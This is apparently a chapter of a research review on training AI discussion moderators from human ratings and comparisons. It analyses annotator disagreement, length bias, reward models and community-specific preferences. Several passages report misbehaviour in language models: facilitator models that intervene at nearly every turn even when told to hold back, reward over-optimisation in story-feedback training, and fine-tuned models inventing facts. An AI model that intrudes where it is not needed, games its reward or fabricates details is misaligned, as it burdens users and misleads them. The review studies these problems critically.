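Raters can score a reply highly and still not choose it when they see an alternative. Lee and colleagues found a mild mismatch of this kind, with their guided model improving ratings more clearly than preference. Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues (2025), in *It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!*, found a larger one when they compared professional moderators' replies with a language model's. Annotators who saw one reply at a time scored the generated ones clearly higher, but those who saw both side by side chose each about equally often.

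The professional replies came from Regulation Room, a website where the public discussed rules proposed by US federal agencies. Its moderators followed written instructions to stay neutral, use plain language, ask for details and draw in other users. They answered about a quarter of some 3,000 comments. Jundi and colleagues left out replies that policed bad behaviour, so the study covers only facilitation.

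The team turned the protocol into instructions for Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, and asked it for replies of about 60 words. Llama answered comments from Regulation Room and from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

Crowd workers then scored 400 replies. Of these, 100 were professional, 100 were Llama's answers to the same comments, 50 were its answers to Regulation Room comments that the moderators had not answered, and 150 were its answers on ChangeMyView. Five annotators judged each reply on 13 questions, including an overall score. The table shows their answers on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) for the 100 comments that received both a professional reply and one from Llama. The last two columns show how closely each property tracked the overall score.

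| Property | Professional average | Generated average | Correlation with overall score, professional | Correlation with overall score, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.63 | 0.80 | | |
| Fits the comment | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Makes clear what to do | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Addresses problems in the comment | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Encouraging | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
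| Curious | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Clear | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

Different people scored the professional and generated replies to each comment, which could distort the gap in ratings, since people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. But nearly all annotators in the moderation study gave generated replies a higher average score than professional ones, so the gap is not due to which annotators scored which replies.

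### A narrow win that is close to a tie

For the comparison, a smaller group judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair. They chose the professional reply in 43% of judgements and the generated one in 41%, called both good in 15% and rejected both in 1%. Jundi and colleagues report the professional lead as statistically significant (p = 0.03). However, 43% and 41% of 300 judgements are 129 and 123 votes, and a simple sign test on those gives a p-value above 0.7, so it is safer to call the result a tie.

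People also judge close comparisons inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, but only 59% when their first preference had been slight.

The tie also depends on the team's decision to exclude an annotator who had chosen the generated reply in 98 of 100 pairs. The order of the replies was random, so this person wasn't just clicking on one side, and the researchers suspect the annotator was reacting to surface features. That is plausible, but a person who reliably likes Llama's style still has a preference. If those 100 judgements had counted, generated replies would have led by 221 votes to at most 131.

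### Did annotators reward style over substance?

Jundi and colleagues suspect that annotators scored generated replies highly for their form, and that seeing a professional reply next to them made the difference in content easier to notice. They point out that generated replies were 37% longer on average (361 against 263, apparently in characters), which may have made them seem more detailed. They also found that the overall score correlated less strongly with whether the reply addressed problems in the comment for generated replies (0.57) than for professional ones (0.72).

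These measurements are sound, but the explanation is a conjecture. The correlations for curiosity and encouragement, which are closer to style, fell by nearly as much as the correlation for addressing problems. Scores for generated replies also varied less than scores for professional ones, with a standard deviation of 0.21 against 0.28, and less variation lowers correlations. A standard correction for this raises 0.57 to about 0.68, which recovers most of the drop from 0.72.

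The annotators also rated the generated replies higher for addressing problems, at 0.70 against 0.56 for the professional replies. A pleasant tone may have inflated that rating too, since a good overall impression tends to raise scores for separate qualities. If so, we can't use the property scores to judge which replies had more substance, and the argument from correlations loses its support.

Length could explain the disagreement only if it swayed people more when they score one reply than when they compare two, and research on other tasks gives little reason to expect that. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. They scored documents against a detailed checklist for some tasks and compared pairs for others. Comparisons recovered the intended order far better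 than scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15, and took less than half the time. But the better documents were usually longer. When the team regenerated the weaker document in each pair so that it was the longer of the two, they estimated that about 66% of the preference for better documents was associated with length. This need not be a bias, because a thorough legal analysis may have to be long.

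Other results on length are mixed. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, human judges favoured longer responses by 12.9%, but Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between the responses people preferred and those they rejected. A team could test the effect of length in moderation by having Llama write replies as short as the professionals' and collecting ratings and comparisons again, which Jundi and colleagues did not do.

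A simpler explanation, which doesn't require bias, is that an average score reflects how much better or worse the replies are, while a comparison records only which reply won. Suppose professional replies were better by 0.1 in 51 of 100 pairs and worse by 0.45 in the other 49. They would narrowly win the comparison but score 0.17 lower on average, the same gap as in the annotators' ratings.

The extremes fit this pattern. The worst professional reply scored 0.2. It answered a commenter who had dismissed most food allergies as parental paranoia, and it said only that data on peanut allergies would be useful to the agency. The worst generated reply scored 0.5. It was friendly, but it asked a commenter why people pirate *Game of Thrones* when the comment had already mentioned a reason. Llama may therefore be better at avoiding bad replies without being better at writing good ones. The researchers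 published the individual judgements, so anyone could check whether a few poor professional replies account for most of the gap.

Finally, besides using different formats, the two studies had different participants. The annotators who gave scores also answered ten narrower questions before the overall one, including some on curiosity, encouragement and other virtues in the protocol. Llama's instructions came from the same protocol, so these questions may have drawn the annotators' attention to what Llama had been told to do.

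### What a reward model would learn from each kind of judgement

A reward model trained on the scores would learn to rate generated replies 0.17 higher than professional ones. The easiest way to do this is to recognise Llama's habits, such as thanking the commenter, praising the point and then asking other users a question. In best-of-$n$ selection, the reward model would favour the drafts that showed these habits most, whether or not they helped with the comment.

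A reward model trained on the comparisons would learn almost no average difference between professional and generated replies. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 129 votes to 123 give a reward gap of $\log(129/123)$, or about 0.05 in favour of the professionals. The model would have to learn what distinguishes winners from losers within each source, and it would have few examples. Bansal and colleagues discarded all "equal" judgements before training because the usual loss cannot learn from them, and doing the same here would leave 252 votes.

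With so little data, excluding one annotator greatly affects the result. Including that person's choices would change the gap from 0.05 in favor of the professionals to about 0.5 in favor of Llama. In the exact solution for preference-based fine-tuning, with $\beta = 0.25$, the first gap multiplies the odds of a Llama-style reply by 0.8 and the second by about 8.

Comparisons would not keep the model from learning to write long replies, either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews research finding that longer answers are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets and that preference training greatly amplifies even a slight skew. Two methods of correcting for length weakened its link to reward, but they also made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. A moderator's note that adds context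 is often longer than a question, so a penalty on length could change the model's strategy as well as its wording.

Neither the ratings nor the comparisons would train a model to stay silent. Llama's replies to the 50 comments that professionals had left alone scored 0.79, about the same as its other replies on Regulation Room. Annotators judged whether a reply was good, not whether the comment needed one, and the comparisons had no option for silence. A model trained on either dataset could therefore intervene even more often than the models Tsirmpas and colleagues tested.

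### Imitating the professionals made the model worse

Jundi and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, on 340 professional replies not used in the test. Annotators preferred the original model's replies to the fine-tuned model's, even though professional replies had tied with those of the larger Llama. They chose the original model's replies 49.7% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 15.7% of the time, and rejected both in 10.3% of cases.

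The researchers suggest that 340 examples were too few. Another cause may be that professional moderators know things the comment doesn't contain, such as what the agency has already published. A model that sees only the comment can copy the confident tone of their replies but has to guess the facts. Researchers studying hotel reviews, whose work is discussed below, found this problem when they trained a model on managers' replies.

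This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't test preference-based fine-tuning. The model was trained to imitate 340 replies, which annotators had not selected for quality, and saw no examples of replies to avoid. Its training used none of the scores or choices. The result shows only that this amount of imitation failed on this model.

The team compared prompts using ratings predicted by the smaller Llama, which gave the larger model's original replies to the Regulation Room comments 0.81. Adding detailed descriptions of the desired properties to the prompt raised this to 0.86, and adding a procedure raised it to 0.88. The procedure was to look for problems in the comment and then decide whether to help the commenter fix them, engage other users, or do both, so it changed how the model chose a strategy. No people judged the new replies, and the gains may partly reflect one Llama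 model's preferences about another's writing.

### Predicting what a particular annotator will think

Before the tasks, annotators described in their own words what they wanted from online discussions and from moderators. Jundi and colleagues added each person's answers to the automatic rater's prompt and asked the rater to predict that person's scores. The average error fell from 0.612 to 0.190 on the scale from 0 to 1. If this works, a forum could estimate how different members would receive a reply without asking them each time.

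The improvement is hard to attribute to the personal answers alone, though, because the team also replaced the rating instructions with a text version of the annotation form and told the model to think before scoring. They could have isolated the effect of the answers by giving the model a different annotator's answers and keeping everything else the same.

The baseline was also easy to beat. Its reported error of 0.309 is what one would get by always guessing about 0.5, the middle of the scale, although the average score was 0.75. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, so always guessing 0.75 would give a root-mean-square error (which weights large misses more heavily) of 0.25. The personalised rater's error was 0.256, which is lower than the earlier prompt's but no better than always guessing the average.

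### What people reward in constructive conversation

Ratings and choices can disagree even when they come from the same people. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) analysed 7,960 conversations between people and 21 language models. Participants rated two to four responses on a 100-point slider, and the conversation continued with the highest-rated model. A classifier estimated how much each response showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and toxicity. The researchers examined which qualities predicted a high score and which predicted that a response would be rated above the alternatives.

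A combined measure of reasoning and nuance was the strongest predictor of both a response's score and its chance of coming first. Responses with personal stories did worse on both. Responses that showed more curiosity tended to get lower scores but were more likely to come first. More toxic responses also tended to get lower scores, but they were more likely to come first only in conversations about controversial topics.

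The winner is the response with the highest score, so a change of raters or instructions cannot explain these reversals. One possible reason is that average scores also reflect differences between conversations. If heated conversations produce more toxic responses and lower scores for all responses, toxicity will correlate with low scores, even if the most toxic response in a heated conversation often wins. A developer who keeps only the winners would then train the model towards toxicity, even though toxic responses get lower ratings overall.

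These findings apply only loosely to moderation. Participants judged answers to their own messages, whereas a moderator's reply also has to work for everyone else in the thread. The analysis also did not control for length, and reasoned, nuanced answers tend to be long. The setting matters too, since curiosity lowered scores here but went with higher scores in Jundi and colleagues' study, where annotators had guidelines stating that moderators should be curious. Participants who thought AI should reflect their own values gave less credit to reasoning and more to curiosity than others did.

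### Training on ratings: feedback for story writers

Two studies from 2026 trained models on ratings or on preference pairs, which Jundi and colleagues did not do. The tasks in both studies resemble facilitation because the model has to respond helpfully to someone's text.

In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained three reward models on existing human ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback on short stories. One predicted whether feedback dealt with the story's biggest problem (priority), one whether it was specific to the story (specificity), and one whether following it would improve the story (actionability). A language model then wrote eight pieces of feedback for each story, and training with group relative policy optimisation made those with above-average reward for that story more likely.

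Five people with writing or editing experience scored the results from 1 to 5. The constructiveness score of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 3.55 to 3.69 when all three rewards counted equally, and to 4.01 when only actionability counted. Training on actionability alone also gave the best human score for priority, 4.45. Preference training on ratings can therefore produce replies that people rate higher, and rewarding the right quality helped more than rewarding all three.

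With all three rewards, the reward models' predicted priority score rose from about 0.67 to 0.87 out of 1, averaged over three story collections, but the human judges' score barely moved, from 4.23 to 4.24 out of 5. For a version of Llama with a short, open-ended prompt, rewards rose on all three collections while its ranking by other language models got worse, which looks like over-optimisation. The penalty for diverging from the original model was very weak ($\beta = 0.002$). In the exact solution, a reward difference of just 0.01 would multiply the odds of a reply by about 148, so small errors in a reward model could have large effects.

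### Training on constructed pairs: replies to hotel reviews

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, used an extended form of direct preference optimisation to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer hotel reviews. They had only one reply to each review, written by a manager, so they had to create the losing replies. Earlier research favours explanations and remedies over apologies and sympathy when a guest complains mainly about slow or inflexible procedures. For those reviews, they had GPT-4 write a losing reply that emphasised the latter. The paired replies differ in strategy by design, as do the replies in Lee and colleagues' study.

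The training changed the model's strategy. For complaints of this kind, the finished model used the recommended emphasis in 22% of its replies, compared with 4% for a version trained without the pairs and 2% for GPT-4. Three human evaluators preferred its replies to negative reviews over GPT-4's in 71.8% of judgements and preferred GPT-4's in 7.2%. For positive reviews, the lead was smaller, at 32.0% to 22.7%, and the rest were ties.

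However, the preferred reply in every training pair was a manager's and the rejected one was GPT-4's. The model could have learned to avoid GPT-4's style as well as the wrong strategy, and the evaluation then compared its replies with GPT-4's. The training also treated the managers' replies as preferred without using any rater's choices, although the evaluators later liked the trained model's replies more than the managers' own.

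The study also tested supervised fine-tuning alone, which made the model's replies to negative reviews less similar to the managers' than they were before any training. Wang and Ge attribute this to the model learning to invent details, because the managers' replies included facts that were not in the reviews, such as whether the hotel had been full that night. When they added those facts to the input during training, invented facts in the finished model's replies fell from 5.8 per reply to fewer than 0.1. A team training on Regulation Room's professional replies could likewise add the agency documents that the moderators had in front of them to the input.

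## Whose preferences are learned: disagreement among experts, crowd workers and communities

Averaging several people's judgements into one reward makes most sense when those people broadly agree. In *PerspectiveMod*, Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) found hardly any agreement, even among experts, on whether a comment needs a moderator at all, a question that comes before choosing a reply.

The 225 comments came from Regulation Room and ChangeMyView, the two forums that Jundi and colleagues also used. Annotators largely agreed on some of them. Only 8% wanted a moderator to respond to a suggestion that employers stagger working hours, while 92% wanted one to respond to a user who accused another of "stubbornly insisting" that an insult wasn't an insult. They split evenly on an argument about what "fiscal" means.

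Finding five experts took nine months. The team wrote to four large news organisations, five Reddit forums and several agencies that run public consultations. Three rounds of appeals on Reddit produced one moderator. Two more experts came from an association of professional facilitators, many of whom mainly run business meetings. The experts earned €12.40 an hour for about ten hours each, or roughly €620 for all five, so money was not the obstacle. A forum that wants to train a model on experts' preferences may struggle to find experts willing to provide them.

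### What near-chance agreement leaves to learn

The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often pairs of annotators agree, $P_o$, with how often they would agree by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

The experts' kappa was 0.055. They flagged under 30% of the comments. If the rate was 25%, two people flagging comments at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly by both saying no, and the experts' kappa would mean they agreed about 64.6% of the time, only two points more. The crowd workers judged the comments in nine batches, and their kappa ranged from -0.095 to 0.221.

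Such a low kappa limits what a reward model can learn. If we treat the experts as interchangeable, kappa equals the variance across comments in the true share of experts who would step in, divided by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average share. At $p = 0.25$, the standard deviation of that share is $\sqrt{0.055 \times 0.1875}$, or about 0.10. For most comments, a perfect model of these experts would therefore predict that between 15% and 35% of experts would step in. It would almost never predict a majority for stepping in, so a moderator trained hard on its scores would almost never step in.

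Majority voting hides this problem. If five people each flagged 25% of the comments at random, at least three of them would flag the same comment in about 10% of cases, or 23 of the 225. The developer would then have a set of comments marked "needs a moderator" that had been selected purely by chance.

Some disagreement of this kind is only about thresholds. Suppose two experts would rank all the comments in the same order of urgency, but one flags the top 10% and the other the top 40%. Their kappa would be only about 0.29. Asking them to rank the comments instead would reveal the shared order, and the forum could then decide how often to intervene.

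Crowd workers probably disagree in large part because they have different thresholds for flagging a comment. Some flagged up to 90% of the comments they saw. Vecchi and colleagues modelled the workers' decisions using their own ratings of each comment's qualities, such as respect and clarity. Differences between workers accounted for about 54% of the variation that these ratings left unexplained, and differences between comments for about 1%. Among experts, each accounted for 15%, so ranking comments would probably resolve less of the disagreement among experts than among crowd workers.

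The two groups also seemed to look for different things. Misinformation, disrespect and inappropriate language best predicted crowd workers' decisions to flag a comment, while constructiveness best predicted the experts' decisions. The experts also disagreed with one another about what kind of intervention a comment needed. One mostly wanted to keep people on topic, while others favoured broadening the discussion or policing it. A model trained on the crowd workers' labels might therefore learn to police the discussion, while the strategy learned from the experts' labels might depend on which expert had labelled the most comments.

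However, the groups worked under different conditions, which limits the comparison between them. Only the experts saw a chart of the eight qualities that most influenced a classifier's prediction for each comment. The crowd workers received two tutorials on moderation and filled in a different form. The chart may have directed the experts' attention, but it didn't make them follow the classifier, whose predictions were essentially uncorrelated with each expert's decisions.

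### People hold back where prompted models step in

Tsirmpas and colleagues asked ten specialists about six-comment excerpts. The specialists were computational social scientists, not working facilitators, but they were cautious like Vecchi and colleagues' experts. On a scale from 1 to 5, they scored whether each excerpt contained behaviour that a facilitator should encourage, behaviour to discourage, or nothing that called for a response. Seven were very cautious and three somewhat less so. They were also more confident in their decisions not to intervene than in their decisions to intervene.

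When the six language models erred, they mostly recommended encouraging people who were getting on fine. In 36 excerpts, the models' majority verdict matched none of the human verdicts. The researchers examined the five most extreme of these and found people telling stories and exchanging views, with no sign of a quarrel. One was a calm conversation about gender, education and changes in the labour market.

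The models may also agree with one another more than the people did. This matters for teams that replace human annotators with several models to get more consistent labels. If the models all tend to intervene, their labels will agree but still be wrong by the standards of every participant.

The human participants' instructions may explain some of the gap. Their guidelines warned that too many interventions could annoy people and that "no one wants to be constantly told what to say". The model prompts printed in the paper contain no such warning. On a second task, which asked only whether to step in after a given comment, the models' answers varied widely. OLMo 3, with 7 billion parameters, answered yes for 99% of the comments to which a human facilitator had responded, and for nearly all the others. Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion, answered yes for only 11% of the comments that had drawn a facilitator's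 response. All six are older open models, and both results suggest that over-intervention depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

### Telling a model to hold back was not enough

An obvious remedy is to add the missing warning to intervene only when necessary. Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, did this in simulated discussions where language models played all the participants and the facilitator. After every comment, the facilitator could reply or stay silent by returning an empty text. It still replied at nearly every opportunity. Only the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed silent noticeably more often than the rest.

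The team generated 720 discussions with six models and compared those without a facilitator to those whose facilitator was given one of three prompts. The basic prompt was only an instruction to keep the discussion civil. Another condensed Regulation Room's guidelines for its human moderators, and the third came from a guide that tells facilitators to avoid giving opinions or making decisions for the group. Without a facilitator, participants' comments had an average toxicity of 0.184 on a scale from 0 to 1, as scored automatically by Perspective API. The basic prompt lowered this by 0.030, the Regulation Room prompt by 0.032 and the third by 0.040.

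Most of the benefit, then, came from having any facilitator at all. The best strategy beat the basic prompt by 0.010, about the same as the standard error of its own effect (0.011). The two detailed prompts had a clearer effect on the facilitator than on the participants. They cut the toxicity of the facilitator's own comments by 33% and 38%, from an already low 0.061, but barely changed how often it spoke.

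The simulations probably exaggerate the problem. Each participant had a 30% chance of being told to behave as a troll, and the others were told to react to toxic comments, so there was more to respond to than in an ordinary thread. The same model also played every part in each discussion. But the simulated participants also commented 97% of the time when the team let them choose whether to, which suggests that chat models generally tend to answer whenever they are given a turn. Real participants might find constant replies more irritating than simulated ones did.

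### Why judgements of replies cannot teach silence

If prompting doesn't teach restraint, preference training might, but only with the right comparisons. Take the cyclist-hating resident's comment, $x$, and suppose that raters have compared every possible question with every possible warning. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only gaps between rewards, we can add any number $c(x)$ to the reward of every written reply to that comment,

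$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x),$$

and the model will predict exactly the same choices. Silence is the one option whose standing does depend on $c(x)$. With a large $c(x)$, every reply beats silence, and with a very negative one, silence beats every reply. The comparisons fit both cases equally well, so they contain no information about which is true.

Collecting more comparisons between non-empty replies doesn't teach the reward model how to score an empty one. Its score for an empty reply still depends on its starting weights and whatever it learned about short texts. Best-of-$n$ selection has the same problem if all $n$ drafts contain text, because it posts the best draft even when posting nothing would be better. Direct preference optimisation uses only the pairs it receives, so any change it makes to the probability of silence is a side effect.

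A few comparisons that include silence would determine $c(x)$. If raters prefer silence over a particular question 60% of the time, the reward for silence is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, higher than the reward for that question. This also determines where silence ranks among all the other replies to that comment. Ratings can determine $c(x)$ too if the scale has a marked point for "no better than posting nothing". Without that point, a high rating shows only that a reply is well made, which is how Llama's answers to comments that professionals had left alone could score so well.

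For a fairer choice between replying and staying out, raters also need to see how similar threads continued without a moderator. They can read the proposed reply, but the benefits of staying out, such as another resident answering or the quarrel ending by itself, would appear only in comments that nobody has written yet.

### When the people affected disagree

A common objection to annotated data is that the annotators are not the people whom moderation affects. The standard example is reclaimed slurs, which the targeted group now uses with pride or affection but which an outsider or an automatic filter may mistake for abuse. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited 21 annotators from the affected communities (Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women). Each annotator judged posts containing one slur against their own community, from a set of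 100 posts per slur.

The annotators decided twice whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first assuming that its author belonged to the community and then assuming that the author did not. The table shows their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when everyone agrees.

| Slur | Agreement if the author is a member | Agreement if the author is an outsider |
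|---|---|---|
| The f-word (against gay people) | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| The b-word (against women) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| The n-word (against Black people) | 0.17 | -0.06 |

Using community members as annotators instead of outsiders did not produce a shared standard. The members disagreed even though the question told them what to assume about who was speaking, so having to guess the speaker's identity cannot be the only reason for the disagreement. Interviews with seven of them pointed to differences in upbringing and personal history.

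The alpha of -0.06 for the n-word may be misleading, though. As Tsirmpas and colleagues note, agreement statistics can be very low when nearly all the answers are the same. If almost every annotator would report almost every use of the n-word by an outsider, alpha could be close to zero even though they agreed about nearly everything. The percentage of matching answers would show whether this happened.

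Missing context explains some of the other disagreements. One annotator recognised a reference to Beyoncé in a post that another found meaningless. Some posts used the f-slur in its British sense of a cigarette, and some used the b-word for a dog. The team recruited annotators through networks for AI researchers, gave them no training, and had only a handful per slur. The study therefore can't show what any of these communities thinks as a whole, but it does show that a few members can't represent the rest.

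Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators with Perspective API, the tool that scored the simulated discussions. For each post, they calculated the difference between the tool's score and the share of annotators who would report it. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.14 when annotators assumed an outsider had written the post and 0.42 when they assumed a member had. The tool has no information about who is speaking, and its scores for the n-word were closer to the annotators' judgments of outsiders. A moderating model given only the text would have the same limitation, and might warn members of a community for the way they talk to each other. Over all three slurs, the two averages were closer together (0.22 for outsiders and 0.30 for members), and for the b-word the difference was larger for outsiders.

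### Keeping each annotator's judgement

The simplest remedy is to store each judgement with the annotator who made it, and train on all the judgements instead of the majority's answer. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) cites surveys which found that this generally works as well as or better than training on a single agreed label. A reward model trained this way can learn that a comment splits people 3 to 2, and a moderator can treat that comment more carefully than one everybody flags.

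Collecting individual labels requires several people to judge each comment, so a fixed budget covers fewer comments. Someone also has to choose a rule for turning those labels into a decision, because a model that predicts a 3-to-2 split still has to reply or stay silent.

A model's own uncertainty may help identify contested comments without all this labelling. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on four datasets about hateful, violent or otherwise unacceptable posts. All four were less certain about posts on which annotators disagreed more. But when a model chose a label that no annotator had given, the larger models (7 and 8 billion parameters) were more confident than the smaller ones. Most posts had only five or six annotators, so other people might have chosen some of those labels. Even so, a system that refers posts for human review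 only when the model is uncertain could miss some of the cases where the model departs furthest from people's views.

### Modelling each community

If members of a forum for historians and a forum for jokes want different things, a developer can learn separate preferences for each forum. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) did this for Reddit communities in *PrefPalette*, using members' votes on each other's comments. They argue that votes reflect preferences more honestly than survey answers do, because annotators may choose the respectable option over the one they enjoy.

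The method breaks preferences into 19 attributes, such as politeness, humour, sarcasm and respect for tradition. A very large language model rewrites comments to have more or less of one attribute while keeping the meaning the same. Small models then learn to detect each attribute from these pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. A preference model learns how much weight to give each attribute in a given context, and predicts which of two comments received more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes).

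Across 45 communities, the system's predictions were on average 46.6% more accurate than those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was only prompted for the task. The comparison favors the system because GPT-4o had not trained on the communities' votes, but Li and colleagues also report better results than a standard reward model. The weights make intuitive sense. A forum for historians valued long answers, a forum for stories about spiteful obedience valued sarcasm, and support groups valued empathy. A developer could use such weights to choose among a moderator's drafts, and members could inspect and dispute them.

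Votes on ordinary comments may be a poor guide to moderation. People may upvote sarcasm from a fellow member but resent it from a moderator. Members who left because of abuse no longer vote, so votes from a community that enjoys insulting newcomers would teach the model to value insults. Training on votes can also require up to 100,000 pairs of comments per community, which a neighbourhood forum will never have. A single profile per community still averages over its members, and the annotations of reclaimed slurs give us reason to distrust such averages.

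### Choosing a panel

Jury learning models annotators individually and makes their weighting explicit by having the developer specify who sits on a panel and in what proportions. The model predicts how each member would judge a comment, and the combined predictions decide the outcome. A forum could give more seats to people targeted by a certain kind of abuse, or to experienced moderators.

The mix of people on a panel can change the moderator's decision. Suppose a model predicts that 20% of experts and 70% of crowd workers would step in on a comment. A panel with equal numbers of each gives 45%, so the moderator stays silent. With two crowd workers for every expert, the figure is 53%, and the moderator replies. Wawer and Chudziak cite research on jury learning as evidence that panel make-up alone can alter a noticeable share of outcomes.

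A developer who aggregates labels by majority also chooses a panel, usually whoever happened to sign up, so the advantage of jury learning is that people can see the choice and argue about it. But it is hard to find a good basis for choosing. In Vecchi and colleagues' data, no single characteristic of the crowd workers, including demographics and experience, did much to explain who flagged more comments. Their opinions had some influence on what they reacted to. For example, those who cared about evidence reacted more strongly to unclear or inappropriate comments. Allocating seats by age or ethnicity could therefore miss the differences that matter, and a panel that represents individuals needs many judgements from each of them.

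Other systems combine people's rankings with a voting rule, as the Habermas Machine does, or use a bridging score, as Community Notes does.

### Sending contested comments to people

A platform can also let the model handle clear cases and pass contested ones to human moderators, but it is hard to recognise which cases are contested before a person has looked at them. Wawer and Chudziak gave one language model five different prompts, each describing a moderator with a different priority, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Under each prompt, the model decided whether to keep or remove a post and wrote a justification. The researchers then measured how similar the justifications were and whether at least four of the five decisions matched.

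They expected posts to be most contested when the versions gave similar reasons but reached different decisions, since this might indicate a conflict of values. They tested this on 1,000 posts by comparing the pattern with how much human annotators had disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Justifications | Decisions | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |
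| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | At least four of five match | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | At least four of five match | 197 | 0.34 |

The order at the top is as predicted, but the difference between 0.81 and 0.73 is small. Most of the useful information seems to come from whether the decisions matched. The bottom two rows fit the framework less well. It treats posts with similar reasons and matching decisions as the best candidates for automation, yet people disagreed more about those posts than about the ones where the reasons differed. With only 41 posts, this may be due to chance.

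The method reached an F1 score of 0.59 at identifying the quarter of posts with the most human disagreement. Simply counting the five votes gave 0.50, and flagging every post would give 0.40. The advantage disappeared when all five versions had the same prompt, so it depends on somebody choosing a good set of perspectives.

The method requires five generated justifications per post, plus human reviewers. Sending every split decision to people would mean reviewing 762 of the 1,000 posts, which would leave little of the work automated. Sending only the 127 with similar justifications is manageable, but would catch at most about half of the most contested quarter. Human review may not settle the matter either. If experts agree as rarely as Vecchi and colleagues' did, the outcome will depend on which reviewer gets the post.

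### The case for a single rule

All these remedies treat disagreement as worth preserving, but there are two good objections to this. The first is that some disagreement is error. An annotator who fails to recognise a song lyric, or reads a mention of a dog as an insult, is not expressing a minority viewpoint that a model should respect. Wawer and Chudziak accept that this applies to their own target, since human disagreement may reflect unclear posts, missing context or careless labelling as well as competing values. Lai and colleagues mention a related criticism, that methods for capturing variation between annotators often fail to separate it from mistakes.

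The second reason is that a platform owes its users consistency. People need to know what will earn them a warning, and they will reasonably complain if that depends on which annotator the model imitates. On this view, the developer should write a detailed rule, train annotators to apply it and treat remaining disagreements as mistakes or as gaps in the rule. Researchers call this prescriptive annotation, in contrast to descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own opinions. The studies of experts and of reclaimed slurs were closer to the descriptive kind, so the low agreement they found doesn't show that people would fail to apply a clear rule.

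Some evidence suggests that carelessness is not the main cause of the disagreement. Tsirmpas and colleagues secretly repeated some excerpts, and eight of their ten participants gave the same verdict every time. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people who nearly always say "stay out" are likely to repeat their verdict anyway. Still, the participants were more consistent with themselves than with each other. On one excerpt, half of them wanted to encourage the people in the thread and half wanted to discourage them, apparently because some focused on polite early remarks and others on a quarrel building at the end. A rule telling annotators which part of the thread to judge could resolve a case like that.

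Clear rules don't remove all disagreement either. Tsirmpas and colleagues cite research in which experienced moderators disagreed substantially even when they worked in the same communities under the same rules. The people who write rules also have preferences. A rule against slurs that makes no exception for reclaimed ones is consistent, but it is enforced mostly against the people it was meant to protect.

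How often to intervene is largely a question of thresholds, and a forum can set and announce one threshold for everybody. Whether a remark is an insult or a joke between friends depends on facts that a general rule can't anticipate, so individual judgements and human review are worth their cost there. Before paying for them, a team can check how much of its annotators' disagreement is error by showing them some comments twice and giving half of the annotators the missing context. If they still disagree, more labels won't help, and the platform will have to decide whose judgement to follow.

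## The Habermas Machine: a mediator trained on participants' rankings

If annotators cannot agree, a developer can ask the people in the discussion instead. Google DeepMind did this with the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). The system reads a small group's opinions on a political question and writes a statement meant to express their common ground. It predicts each member's preferences separately, then combines the predictions with a voting rule. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose work ties the legitimacy of political decisions to public argument among free and equal citizens.

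The system summarises a group's views, which is one kind of facilitation, but it doesn't choose between asking, warning and staying silent. Its method of combining several people's preferences would still work on any set of drafts, including a moderator's.

### From five opinions to one statement

A typical group has five people and takes about an hour to consider three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never talk to each other. Each spends five minutes writing a private opinion, on average 65 words long. The system returns several group statements, and participants score how strongly they endorse each one and how good its argument is, then rank them. The statement with the best combined ranking goes back to the group, and everyone writes a private critique of it. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, which participants score and rank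 again. Finally, they choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

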